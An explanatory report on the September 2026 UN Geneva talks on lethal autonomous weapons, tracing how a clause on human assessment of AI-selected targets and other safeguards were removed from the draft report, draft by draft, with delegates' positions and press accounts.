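# The removal of human checks on AI-selected targets from the UN draft on autonomous weapons, September 2026

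## The Geneva talks and the weapons they concern

On 4 September 2026, the last day of United Nations talks in Geneva, diplomats from the United States and Russia removed a provision from draft rules on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. The provision would have required people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The *Washington Post* reported the removal on 26 September, citing three people familiar with the closed-door discussions and documents its reporters had reviewed; IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarizes the report. According to the *Post*, the two delegations also removed requirements that such weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that their users weigh ethical considerations.

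The deleted provision, here called the human review clause, is harder to confirm than the other deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), published on 7 September, names the same two governments and lists cuts to the wording on ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, but does not mention a review of targets. It also reports that the adopted text still affirms the need for human control and judgement. The *Post* is therefore the main source for the claim that a check on targets was removed. How much its removal matters depends on which weapons the draft covered and what "review" could have meant for them.

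### The convention and the Group

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and many governments would like to add one on autonomous weapons.

States first discussed the subject there in informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and at a review conference in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group). Despite its name, the Group is a diplomatic forum, open to every party to the treaty as well as to other states, international organisations and campaign groups. Its record before 2024 was modest. It produced some guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019, ended a round of work in April 2021 without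 agreeing on a substantive report, and issued short reports over the next two years.

In 2023 the parties gave the Group a more ambitious mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with "other possible measures". An element here is a passage that could go into a later document. The parties disagreed about whether that document should be a binding treaty, a political declaration or technical guidance, so they left the question open.

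Delegates kept returning to the point. On the first day of the final session Türkiye's delegate objected that "should" had turned into "must" in paragraph after paragraph, and asked for an express statement that the elements created no new obligations. "We are not making a legally binding instrument," the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, replied, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the machine-made transcripts of the meetings. The Turkish worry makes sense all the same once one sees what the text was for. It bound nobody in itself, but it was the obvious starting point for any treaty, and wording that survived in it would be hard to dislodge later. (No treaty negotiation has followed so far: Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the November review conference ended with no such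 mandate, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that talks will go on until 2028.)

The Group spent 30 days in formal session on this mandate, ten each year from 2024 to 2026, and held many informal consultations in between. From the second session of 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair, In den Bosch, revised as positions shifted. He turned the June 2026 version into the substantive part of a draft final report, which he circulated on 7 July and revised on 3 September. When he presented the result a week after its adoption, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he dated the adoption to Friday 4 September. Delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, after he proposed on Friday evening to "stop the clock".

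Consensus in the CCW means that a decision passes only if no party objects. The drafters worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a paragraph that delegations had tolerated for a year could still be changed on the last evening, and any delegation could refuse to accept the whole report unless a passage was deleted. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties, more than half of the 128, that supported moving to negotiations on binding rules, but there was no vote in which they could use that majority. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch reminded delegates that the report was "what we collectively can agree to". Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that a day later US and Russian opposition still left it doubtful that there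 would be an agreement.

Every party formally has the same veto, so a government that wanted the human review clause could have refused a report that lacked it. But if three years of talks ended with no text, a state that hopes for a treaty would lose the draft it meant to build on, while a state that thinks existing law is good enough would lose little. That difference probably did as much as the veto itself to favour deletion.

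### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The Group's *Rolling text* on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons joined to other technology that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in to do any of the three. The drafters called this a "characterization" rather than a "definition" and reserved the right to change it. Roughly, to identify is to work out what a sensor has detected, to select is to choose it as the thing to strike, and to engage is to use force against it. People still switch such a weapon on and choose its settings, and the December draft states that a weapon remains in the category even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

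Under the December draft, a weapon that wrecks equipment and injures nobody can still fall within the characterization of a lethal autonomous weapon. The US delegation wanted the characterization to include "with lethal force", while France's ambassador opposed defining lethality, arguing that the law of armed conflict has no such concept. Falling within the characterization does not make a weapon unlawful. Several delegations stressed this in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, saying that a separate part of the text dealt with prohibitions.

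Harpy, a munition made by the Israeli company IAI, is an example of an autonomous weapon. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it towards an area without knowing where any particular target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions and compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives on the emitter when it confirms a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People decide that radars of this kind are fair targets, and the munition finds the individual radar. Such technology can be decades old. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, entered service in 1980. It searches, evaluates threats, tracks and fires with no operator input during the engagement, according to Sari's *Target Selection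 by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026).

A decision-support system sifts information and proposes targets, and officers decide whether to strike them. IANS repeats an earlier *Washington Post* report that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. The chatbot helped planners with work that analysts would otherwise have done, and did not fire any weapons.

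The Geneva draft did not cover the Iran case, although the press description of the human review clause, as a human check on targets that AI has picked, fits that case better than it fits Harpy. The draft's characterization, in paragraph 25, excluded a system where the personnel behind an attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets". France's ambassador said on the first day of the session that if a human does the targeting, the text does not apply and the ordinary law of armed conflict applies instead. Keeping or deleting the clause would therefore not have changed the rules for planners who consult a chatbot, except perhaps by example.

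"A group of targets" could mean several trucks that an officer has picked out or every truck of a certain type. On the last day, In den Bosch explained on the record, according to the United Nations transcript, that a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category, and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. He added that the test is what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers built it for. This test is a little hard to reconcile with an exclusion that depends on what people do in a given attack, and his answer was that delegations should read the two together.

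### Four human roles

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all these weapons. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those responsible for an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

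These duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", in the words of the December draft. An autonomous weapon selects its particular target after the people who launched it have made their decision. Any demand for a human check is therefore partly about when, between planning and impact, a person must do the checking, and what they must have in view. News reports tend to conflate four different answers, all of which can be illustrated with a radar-hunting munition such as Harpy.

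Suppose first that the munition finds an emitter, sends its data to an operator and waits for the operator to approve the target before attacking. In US military policy, this is a "semi-autonomous" weapon with a "human in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes such weapons as engaging only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The category includes many guided missiles, which steer themselves once someone has chosen a target.

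A commander might instead approve a class of targets and an area before launch, such as hostile air-defence radars inside a given zone for the next three hours. Harpy works in this way. Sari points out that people have by then judged that active hostile radars are military objectives, assembled the signal library and fixed how confident a match must be. They have not looked at the thing the munition will strike. Much of the December draft's text on human judgement and control concerns this kind of approval, since it called for limits on the types of targets, the duration and geographical scope of an operation, and the number of engagements. In the July 2026 draft, the measures on the human role were in paragraph 36, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged governments to keep their level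 of detail.

Under supervision with the power to abort, or "human on the loop", a strike goes ahead unless the operator stops it, whereas a requirement to approve each target prevents any strike the operator has not authorized. The operator may be watching the same screen in either case. Supervision also needs a working radio link, but autonomous weapons appeal to militaries partly because they could operate where an enemy has jammed communications. The December draft called for people to be able to deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" for the weapon to carry a mechanism to destroy or neutralize itself. Because such a mechanism can work with nobody watching, the draft did not require a supervisor.

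Finally, a person can assess legality in general, without a particular target in view. Lawyers do this when they review a new weapon before a state acquires it, and commanders do it when they judge that a certain use of the weapon in a certain sector would be lawful. The US directive on autonomous weapons is closest to this role. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

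The December draft also called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". In the Lieber Institute article, Sari says this could mean either that a human must answer for the assessment without necessarily carrying out every part of it, or that only a human may carry it out. Sari considers only the first reading tenable and attributes the second to the ICRC. The choice matters for a weapon like Harpy because, under the second reading, a person would have to make the legal assessment before the munition has found a target.

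Of these roles, only the approval of each target matches what most newspaper readers would understand by "review" in the *Post*'s phrase. It is also the hardest to fit into rules for autonomous weapons. Once personnel determine the specific target, the exclusion in paragraph 25 arguably takes the weapon outside the characterization for that attack. Requiring such approval every time would have nearly forbidden autonomous operation, whereas most of the draft set conditions for using these weapons lawfully. The human review clause therefore either required less than the press description suggests or was a near-prohibition placed among the safeguards, and only its wording can settle which.

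## What the draft said about human checks on targets

The December 2025 draft did not expressly require anyone to review a target that AI had identified. The closest provision was the second half of a measure on the chain of command, under which a human would assess the legal obligations that apply to the weapon's use. It is the most likely candidate for the human review clause, but this is inferred, because IANS only paraphrases the clause and Human Rights Watch does not name a review of targets among the deletions. Delegates discussed the passage in open session, so it can be traced through their remarks almost to the final evening.

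### The wording in December 2025

The third part of the GGE on LAWS rolling text dealt mainly with the use of these weapons. Its paragraph 6 stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep their use and effects within international law, particularly IHL. Paragraph 7 gave an open-ended list of five measures, lettered A to E, through which states "should" ensure this. The word "should" made each measure a recommendation.

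Measure A called for a responsible chain of command and control, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human", especially regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. It also called for due regard for ethical considerations.

Measure A set no time for the assessment and did not oblige anyone to look at the particular object the weapon had selected. An officer who asked before launch what a munition was likely to strike in a certain valley, and whether such strikes would be lawful, would arguably have done everything it required. Measure B, directly below, also suggests an assessment made in advance, because it used "effects" for things that those responsible for the weapon must be able to anticipate. Measure A could be read more strictly, on the grounds that the immediate effect of a selection function is a selected target, so whoever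 assesses that effect has to see the target, but this reading strains the word "effect".

The other measures set limits within which the machine could choose targets. Measure B restricted the types of targets, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements. Measure C barred a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for instance by learning in real time, without human intervention. Measure D concerned deactivation and self-destruction, and Measure E confined the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. None of the five measures required a person to act between the selection of a particular target and the strike.

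### The wording from June to September 2026

In den Bosch circulated a new rolling text on 5 June 2026 and included it in the draft report of 7 July, so the two count as one version here. The measures on the human role became paragraph 36(a) to (d). Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, describes the first measure as oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations.

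Measure E had disappeared by then. The ICRC wanted to restore part of it by restricting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It worried about objects that are military only for a time. For example, a civilian bus that has carried troops may have returned to civilian use before the weapon strikes it.

On 11 August In den Bosch circulated "additional suggestions", which he said did not revise the draft report and were meant to help delegations find compromises. They put the measures in paragraph 38 and dropped the limit on the number of engagements. They also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", because some delegations found it unclear what "human" meant directly before "control". The meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) also lists a separate suggestion dated 31 August, which concerned only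 paragraph 25, the characterization.

The July draft had included an assurance that none of this implied constant direct human control. The suggestions removed it and added a sentence to paragraph 36 under which human beings could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use would comply with applicable IHL. In den Bosch said the condition was meant to ensure that people actually exercised judgement, especially where their control was indirect, according to the United Nations transcript for 1 September.

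The human assessment remained in the draft this round as paragraph 38(a). That afternoon the United Arab Emirates delegate endorsed it in wording close to December's, while several other delegations asked for it to be cut back or rewritten.

It probably survived the revision of 3 September too. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said when introducing that text that he had split one of the measures, now in paragraph 37, in two. Some delegations had told him that the point of the measure lay in its beginning, so he gave the beginning its own sub-paragraph. He kept the rest in another because many delegations considered it essential. The machine-made transcript does not preserve the letter of the measure he split, but the description fits the old 38(a). Israel's delegation had wanted to keep only the opening words of that measure, on the chain of command. The split would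 also explain why the measure on mission parameters, which had been C in every earlier version, appears to have become D in the September revision.

The paragraph numbers then changed again. The United Nations transcript shows that when Türkiye's delegate spoke on Friday, shortly before In den Bosch stopped the clock, she cited paragraph 36D for mission parameters and paragraph 37 for legal reviews. The letter D is slight evidence that the human assessment, or a replacement for it, was still in the draft, because mission parameters should otherwise have moved back to C.

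| Provision | 18 December 2025 | 7 July 2026 | 11 August suggestions | 3 September | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessment of legal obligations | III.7A | 36(a) | 38(a) | 37(b) | Probably the clause reported as deleted |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | III.7B | 36(b) | 38(b) | 37(c) | No reported deletion |
| Human authority over mission parameters | III.7C | 36(c) | 38(c) | 37(d) | Cited as 36(d) on 4 September |
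| Deactivation or neutralization | III.7D | 36(d) | 38(d) | 37(e) | No reported deletion |
| Defined perimeter, military objects only | III.7E | Gone | – | – | Gone by July |
| Manufacture, acquisition and stockpiling | III.4 | 34 | 34 | Gone | Deleted by the chair |

The letters (b), (c) and (e) in the September column follow from the division of the first measure.

### Which provision the press meant

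As IANS reports it, the *Post* described people reviewing AI-identified military targets before an attack. Measure A matches most of this description. It includes a human assessment tied to the functions of identification and selection, but sets no time for it.

Its position in the text also counts in its favour. The phrase on ethical considerations was in the same measure, and both the *Post* and Human Rights Watch report that the reference to ethics was removed. A single deletion at the end of the measure would have removed both, and a reporter reading a marked-up document might well count two removals. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), another summary of the *Post*'s article, refers to provisions on "ethics and oversight". Human Rights Watch also used the word "oversight" for this measure, though that may be coincidence.

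The August condition in paragraph 36 is another candidate for the deleted check. Unlike measure A, it implies a check before the attack, because a determination based on anticipated effects has to come first. Israel's delegate complained, in the United Nations transcript, that it might be read as "requiring human determination in each specific use". A duty to decide before every attack that the attack will be lawful is close to a duty to review. But the condition did not mention targets or their identification. As far as one can tell, the human assessment was still in the draft on the last day. It is less clear that the condition was, because In den Bosch had revised paragraph 36 by Thursday morning to reflect the previous evening's talks.

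A third possibility is that the *Post*'s sources meant wording from the closed meetings that appeared in no published draft. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, noted that the agreed text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it, so early accounts depended heavily on people who had attended the meetings. Measure A still seems the best match, though not by a wide margin.

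Human Rights Watch did not list the change, perhaps because it treated the whole passage as the reference to ethics, or because some weaker form of the assessment stayed. On 1 September the US delegation had proposed a separate measure calling for "assessments of the anticipated effects" of using the weapon, including expected harm to civilians and civilian objects. This version kept an assessment but left out the words "by a human" and the mention of identification and selection. If delegates settled on something like it, the *Post*'s sources could fairly have said that human review was gone, while an organisation looking mainly at the general requirement of human control might have missed the change. Such a replacement would also explain why mission parameters still had the letter D on Friday, but so would a plain deletion a few hours later.

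### What each human role would demand in one attack

A commander sends a munition to find and attack hostile air-defence radars for three hours in an area twenty kilometres across. In the second hour, it detects a signal that matches its library. The signal comes from a hostile radar that its crew has just parked beside a village clinic. The radar is a military objective, but whether the attack is lawful now depends on the harm to the clinic and on whether anyone can consider that harm.

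If a person must approve every target, the munition reports the location and waits. An operator has to confirm that the emitter is a radar, notice the clinic, weigh the likely harm against the value of destroying the radar, and then approve or refuse the strike. This works only if the communications link is working and the radar is still on when the operator decides.

A commander who approves a class of targets and an area has to do that weighing before launch, for radars nobody has located yet. The commander has to find out where the villages are and exclude them from the area, or shorten the mission so that information about the area has less time to go out of date. If the commander leaves this village inside the boundary, the munition will dive on a radar it detects there.

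Under supervision with a power to abort, a person watches a screen during the flight and has to notice the clinic and call off the munition between the match and the impact. If the link fails or the supervisor looks away, the strike goes ahead.

Under a general assessment of legality, lawyers will have checked months earlier whether the munition can tell a military radar from a civilian one, and the commander will have judged that using it against radars in this sector is lawful. They may have allowed for some risk to clinics in general, but they will not have considered this particular clinic.

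The commander's work before launch would have satisfied measure A, and perhaps even the general assessment would have, provided someone had considered the likely effects in that sector. Delegations that wanted strong wording noticed a similar weakness in the August condition. Bangladesh's delegate asked that it ensure "more than a general legal assessment" and tie the human determination to the circumstances of the attack. Norway's delegate objected that the condition treated a determination before activation as enough even if circumstances changed afterwards, as they do when a radar moves next to a clinic. Norway proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgements, including when a change requires a fresh assessment. Measure A set no timing for its assessment either.

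If measure A was the clause the negotiators removed, they took out an explicit call for a human to make the legal assessment. On the more natural reading, the draft had no rule for them to remove that required someone to approve each target.

### Why a check on every target clashes with the definition

Another reason to doubt that the draft required crews to approve each target is that such a rule would come close to a ban on autonomous weapons. The December draft described an autonomous weapon as one that does its targeting without an operator stepping in. A crew that approved each target would be stepping in every time, so it would no longer seem to be using an autonomous weapon, while a crew that skipped the approval would be using one in violation of the text.

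The contradiction is slightly weaker than it looks, because the final characterization depends on what a weapon can do. A munition that can finish an attack on its own would stay in the category even when its crew chooses to approve each target. A rule on approval could sensibly govern how people use such a weapon.

The same paragraph excludes a weapon from the category when the personnel "determine" the specific target or group of targets. It is unclear whether an operator who approves a target found by the machine has determined it. If so, each approval takes the weapon out of the category for that attack, and the puzzle returns. If determining means choosing the target oneself, the weapon stays in and the rule makes sense. On the last day, In den Bosch explained that a specific group is one the personnel "have themselves determined", which points towards the second reading but does not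 settle the question.

Delegates disagreed about what this exclusion covered. Norway's delegate, in the United Nations transcript for 1 September, took it to be very narrow, covering for example a vehicle with a known licence plate or a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. On that reading, three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not count as one specific group. Israel's delegate thought that the critical human judgement was complete once personnel had determined the target, regardless of exactly when the weapon engaged it. Brazil's delegate saw a danger that, on Israel's view, a government could exempt a weapon merely because someone had named a target, even if the operators knew nothing of the circumstances in which the weapon would eventually strike it.

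Another way to avoid the clash is to put the human decision earlier. In den Bosch asked in 2025 whether people could, in some situations, exercise judgement and control more indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). By September 2026, most of the delegations that spoke on the point accepted some form of this. Even the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that the text did not mean constant direct control over systems. Sri Lanka's delegate came closest to the opposite view. She called the word "indirect" a loophole that could let machines attack without real-time human supervision, though she too acknowledged the practical limits on control in operations.

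Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no one can abort the attack. Norway's delegate answered that the phrase required less than they feared, because people would only have to be able to apply a judgement to the system at the moment the law demands one.

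All of this concerned a power to intervene. A duty to approve each target would have been far more demanding, and delegations this sensitive to the weaker idea would surely have attacked it at length if it had been in the chair's text. Their objections to measure A were milder, namely that it mixed legal assessment with the chain of command or that states understand their legal obligations differently.

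### What else went and what survived

The report of 4 September also lost other elements, including the four qualities on the Human Rights Watch list, which were predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft did not mention them. They entered the text during 2026 and appeared in the July draft as paragraph 39(c). People can foresee how a predictable weapon will behave and count on a reliable one to behave that way consistently. They can understand why an explainable weapon chose a target, and a traceable one leaves a record of how it did so. The ICRC connected these requirements with the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. They bear directly on a check made before launch, because an officer can hardly assess the effects of a selection function whose choices nobody can foresee.

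Some of that idea remained in the adopted report. In den Bosch presented the report a week later and said its measures on risk rested on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. This requirement is looser than predictability, and it now depends largely on the word "anticipated".

The December draft already required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in "the design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. For the radar munition, engineers make many decisions during design and development, including how close a match must be before the weapon attacks. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development. However, the text that Türkiye's delegate discussed on Friday still included legal reviews, which in the December wording covered the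 study and development of a weapon.

Human Rights Watch also writes that the text, which had covered all international law, now covers only IHL. That may overstate the change. In den Bosch described the adopted requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase based on the convention's preamble. Norway's delegate had understood similar wording to include human rights law as far as it applies in war. Pakistan's delegate disliked that wording, arguing that some relevant obligations arise before anyone contemplates an attack. The broader reference to international law had been in the paragraph on human judgement and control since at least December, but In den Bosch had added it to the paragraph on lawful use only in August.

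In den Bosch himself removed the paragraph on manufacture, acquisition and stockpiling from the 3 September revision, before the final day. Under that paragraph, states would have refrained from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for training and countermeasures. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted its removal.

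The surviving text is still substantial. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report characterizes autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. In den Bosch's summary adds an account of how people exercise that control, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility and accountability. On Friday, paragraph 36D still contained the rule on mission parameters. Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that her government understands the rule does not stop a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters a human authorized beforehand, as radar-hunting munitions already do.

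## How the wording was removed

When the final session opened on Monday 31 August 2026, the draft still called for a human to assess the legal obligations that apply to an autonomous weapon's use. By the early hours of Saturday 5 September, delegates had adopted a report. According to the *Post*, the United States and Russia had removed the human review of targets from it. The machine-made transcripts published by the United Nations (2026), which are not official records, cover the debate up to Friday evening. The only accounts of the hours after that come from people close to the talks and the reporters who spoke to them.

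### Monday to Wednesday

In den Bosch began the week by telling delegates that their time had "effectively run its course" and that they were now responsible for delivering a report, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegates spent Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning on the characterization of autonomous weapons, then turned to the four paragraphs on the human role, numbered 35 to 38 at that stage.

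He called his August changes to paragraph 36 a "package deal". In the first sentence he had put "control" before "human judgment", which suited delegations that disliked the phrase "human control". The second sentence, which included the condition that people determine an attack would be lawful, was meant to help balance the first. A delegation that accepted the new word order but rejected the condition would be keeping only the part of the deal that favored it.

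The US delegation welcomed the word order but objected to the condition, denying that existing law requires "a specific determination of legal compliance" or that one is always possible in practice. It also agreed with Türkiye's delegate, who had just said that human control is not a rule of customary international law. Customary law is the unwritten law that develops from what states consistently do in the belief that they are obliged to. Türkiye asked for several changes in the same direction, including a return to "should" in paragraph 37, which listed factors to consider, and the restoration of the assurance that nobody was demanding constant direct control.

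On the other side, the European Union said that people must retain judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle, and supported the list of measures meant to ensure this. Stop Killer Robots called the measures "crucial to the value of the text overall". The dispute was therefore public three days before the closed session that the *Post* later reported on.

One far-reaching US proposal that morning concerned paragraph 35, which required users of autonomous weapons to comply with "international law, in particular" IHL. The US delegate wanted to narrow this to the "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", and pointed out that the phrase already appears in the convention's preamble. Türkiye wanted the paragraph to mention only IHL.

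Delegates discussed paragraph 36 again on Wednesday evening. The recording of that day's formal meeting (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026) lasts just under 50 minutes. UN meetings usually have three-hour slots, so delegates may already have been doing much of their bargaining elsewhere.

### Thursday's draft

In den Bosch circulated his revised draft on Thursday morning and gave delegates until 12:30 to read it. He told them they had "a day and a half left to get the job done", according to that day's transcript (United Nations, 2026).

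He had taken the phrase from the preamble and, much like the US delegate, defended it as language that every party had already agreed to. He did not give way, however, on the terms in paragraph 39. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms under IHL, but he kept them because the paragraph mattered a great deal to many others, and he added an explanation of what they required. His description fits the passage on predictability, reliability and similar qualities. Armenia's delegate also welcomed that safeguards on reliability had stayed in, so these qualities were almost certainly still in the draft at midday on Thursday.

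The first reactions were mostly favourable. Canada, France and South Korea were ready to accept the text as it stood, and Portugal said it could happily support it. Others accepted it with a warning. Switzerland's delegate called it a "possible landing zone" and "a minimum substantive basis", and said any further deletion or dilution could jeopardise the whole package. Brazil's delegate also called the text a landing zone and said wholesale deletion or further dilution would be "untenable". Belgium's delegate found the revised paragraphs far from perfect but acceptable, and added that "the only way to build from here is up".

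Russia and the United States spoke last before lunch, and neither rejected the draft. The Russian delegate called it a step in the right direction, but said that some points needed "fine-tuning" and that his delegation had not had time to study the new wording. The US delegate judged the draft by three tests that Switzerland had proposed. He said it did well on two of them, combining prohibitions with regulations and being useful as a basis for further work. The third was whether it stated the law correctly, which he called "really a technical exercise".

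The US delegation wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark everything else as not law. At least in the American view, "everything else" includes predictability, reliability, ethical considerations and a human determination before each attack, so the exercise could affect more of the text than it first appeared to. In den Bosch seems to have seen this risk. He agreed that the law had to be right, but answered "pas trop de zèle" (not too much zeal) and reminded delegates that time was short.

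In den Bosch also decided that delegates would skip paragraph 25 and the human-role paragraphs, now numbered 34 to 37, when they went through the draft paragraph by paragraph that afternoon. Many delegations had told him that the four human-role paragraphs belonged together, and he thought "an informal mode" suited them better, so he set them aside for a meeting that night. The public record of the debate on the human role largely stops at that point. He presented the move as his own choice, made for practical reasons, and he had used similar evening meetings earlier in the week for the characterization.

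### Friday and the adoption

By Friday the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported, two diplomatic sources told Reuters. Two disputes remained, Reuters reported, one over words such as "lethality" and the other over the section on human judgement and control. One source feared that delegates might run out of time and that key provisions could be dropped after several years of discussion.

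A senior diplomat told Reuters that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. Two diplomats said that Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. One of them took this as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus. That is possible, since a government that only wanted the talks to fail could have objected at the end. The Russian mission did not comment, and the US mission did not immediately respond.

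Le Poidevin's sources provide the best evidence from the time. They spoke before anyone knew the outcome, so they were not explaining a disappointing result in hindsight. However, they did not say which deletions the two governments wanted.

At the last formal meeting before the adoption, In den Bosch read out his understanding of paragraph 25. Türkiye's delegate then gave her adoption statement early, explaining that she would be unable to deliver it when the report was adopted. She said her government was ready to join a consensus on the basis of "the paragraphs we agreed on so far", so some of the text was evidently still unsettled. In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that keeps a meeting officially on its last day, which is why the adoption is dated Friday. According to the United Nations transcript, he asked the High Contracting Parties to return at 19:30 to "finalise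 and adopt the final report".

According to a note on the same transcript, the recording originally ran for three hours and fourteen minutes. The version now online lasts nine minutes. The missing three hours were probably a long wait while delegates talked off the record, because the transcript comes from the longer version and contains only about nine minutes of speech.

The talks then went on late into the night. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that Washington had sought flexibility in several areas of the text, including those on the exercise of human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

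### The *Washington Post*'s account

The most detailed account of the last day appeared three weeks later in the *Post*, in an article that NV quotes at length. The *Post* wrote that US and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for roughly 15 hours. Each government had brought about ten lawyers, and the changes came so quickly that smaller delegations "were left dizzied". The session was closed, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the paper that State Department diplomats led the US team together with Pentagon representatives and lawyers "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy". The State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the paper's requests for comment.

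Other outlets retold the article, and their accounts conflict on some details, most importantly on who the three unnamed sources were. NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language summary, *США и Россия добились исключения из правил ООН требования о человеческом контроле* (2026), calls them participants in the talks. NV and IANS call them people familiar with the talks, and 谭 (2026) in effect does the same in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua. The difference matters because a participant would have seen the changes being made, whereas a campaigner who had to leave the room could only pass on what delegates said afterwards. The weaker description is safer, since three of the four outlets agree on it. That makes the documents the *Post*'s reporters reviewed more important, but none of these summaries describes them.

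The 15 hours reported for the final revisions probably cover the whole last day of negotiations, including the formal meeting at which Türkiye's delegate spoke, rather than 15 hours of unbroken rewriting by two delegations. IANS reports that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, while *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) describes intensive revision during the final 15 hours of the negotiations. Counting back 15 hours from one or two in the morning gives ten or eleven on Friday morning, about when a day of meetings would begin.

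IANS compares the number of legal experts on each side with the number that many other countries sent. The sentence that NV quotes instead compares about ten lawyers with the whole "diplomatic presence of other delegations", which would put a typical delegation at five or six people in total. A team of that size, working late at night, would have struggled to assess the legal effect of each change before the next one arrived. This was a serious disadvantage because the paragraphs of the human-role section depended on each other.

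IANS could give the impression that all the negotiations were closed. NV and 谭 mention a single closed session, which fits the transcripts better, because delegates had argued about the human role on the record on Tuesday. A closed session also doesn't show that the two governments had the room cleared. In den Bosch had moved the human-role paragraphs into informal talks the day before, and on Friday he called back only "the High Contracting Parties", which excludes observers, though he may have used the phrase out of habit.

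### Who was responsible

A delegation could threaten to withhold consensus, but it could not delete text itself. In den Bosch, as chair, had to present the shorter text to the meeting, and every other party had to let it pass. Saying that the United States and Russia "removed" a provision is shorthand for this process. Some of the changes that critics regretted did not originate with either government.

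| Change | When it happened | Who made or sought it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of engagements dropped | August suggestions | In den Bosch, who cited a lack of consensus |
| Manufacture, acquisition and stockpiling deleted | Thursday's draft | In den Bosch, after objections to its wording |
| "International law" narrowed | At least partly in Thursday's draft | In den Bosch, in a phrase the United States had proposed; Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States |
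| Predictability and reliability deleted | After midday on Thursday | The United States and Russia, according to the *Post* and Human Rights Watch |
| Explainability and traceability deleted | Probably after midday on Thursday | "Certain states", including the same two, according to Human Rights Watch |
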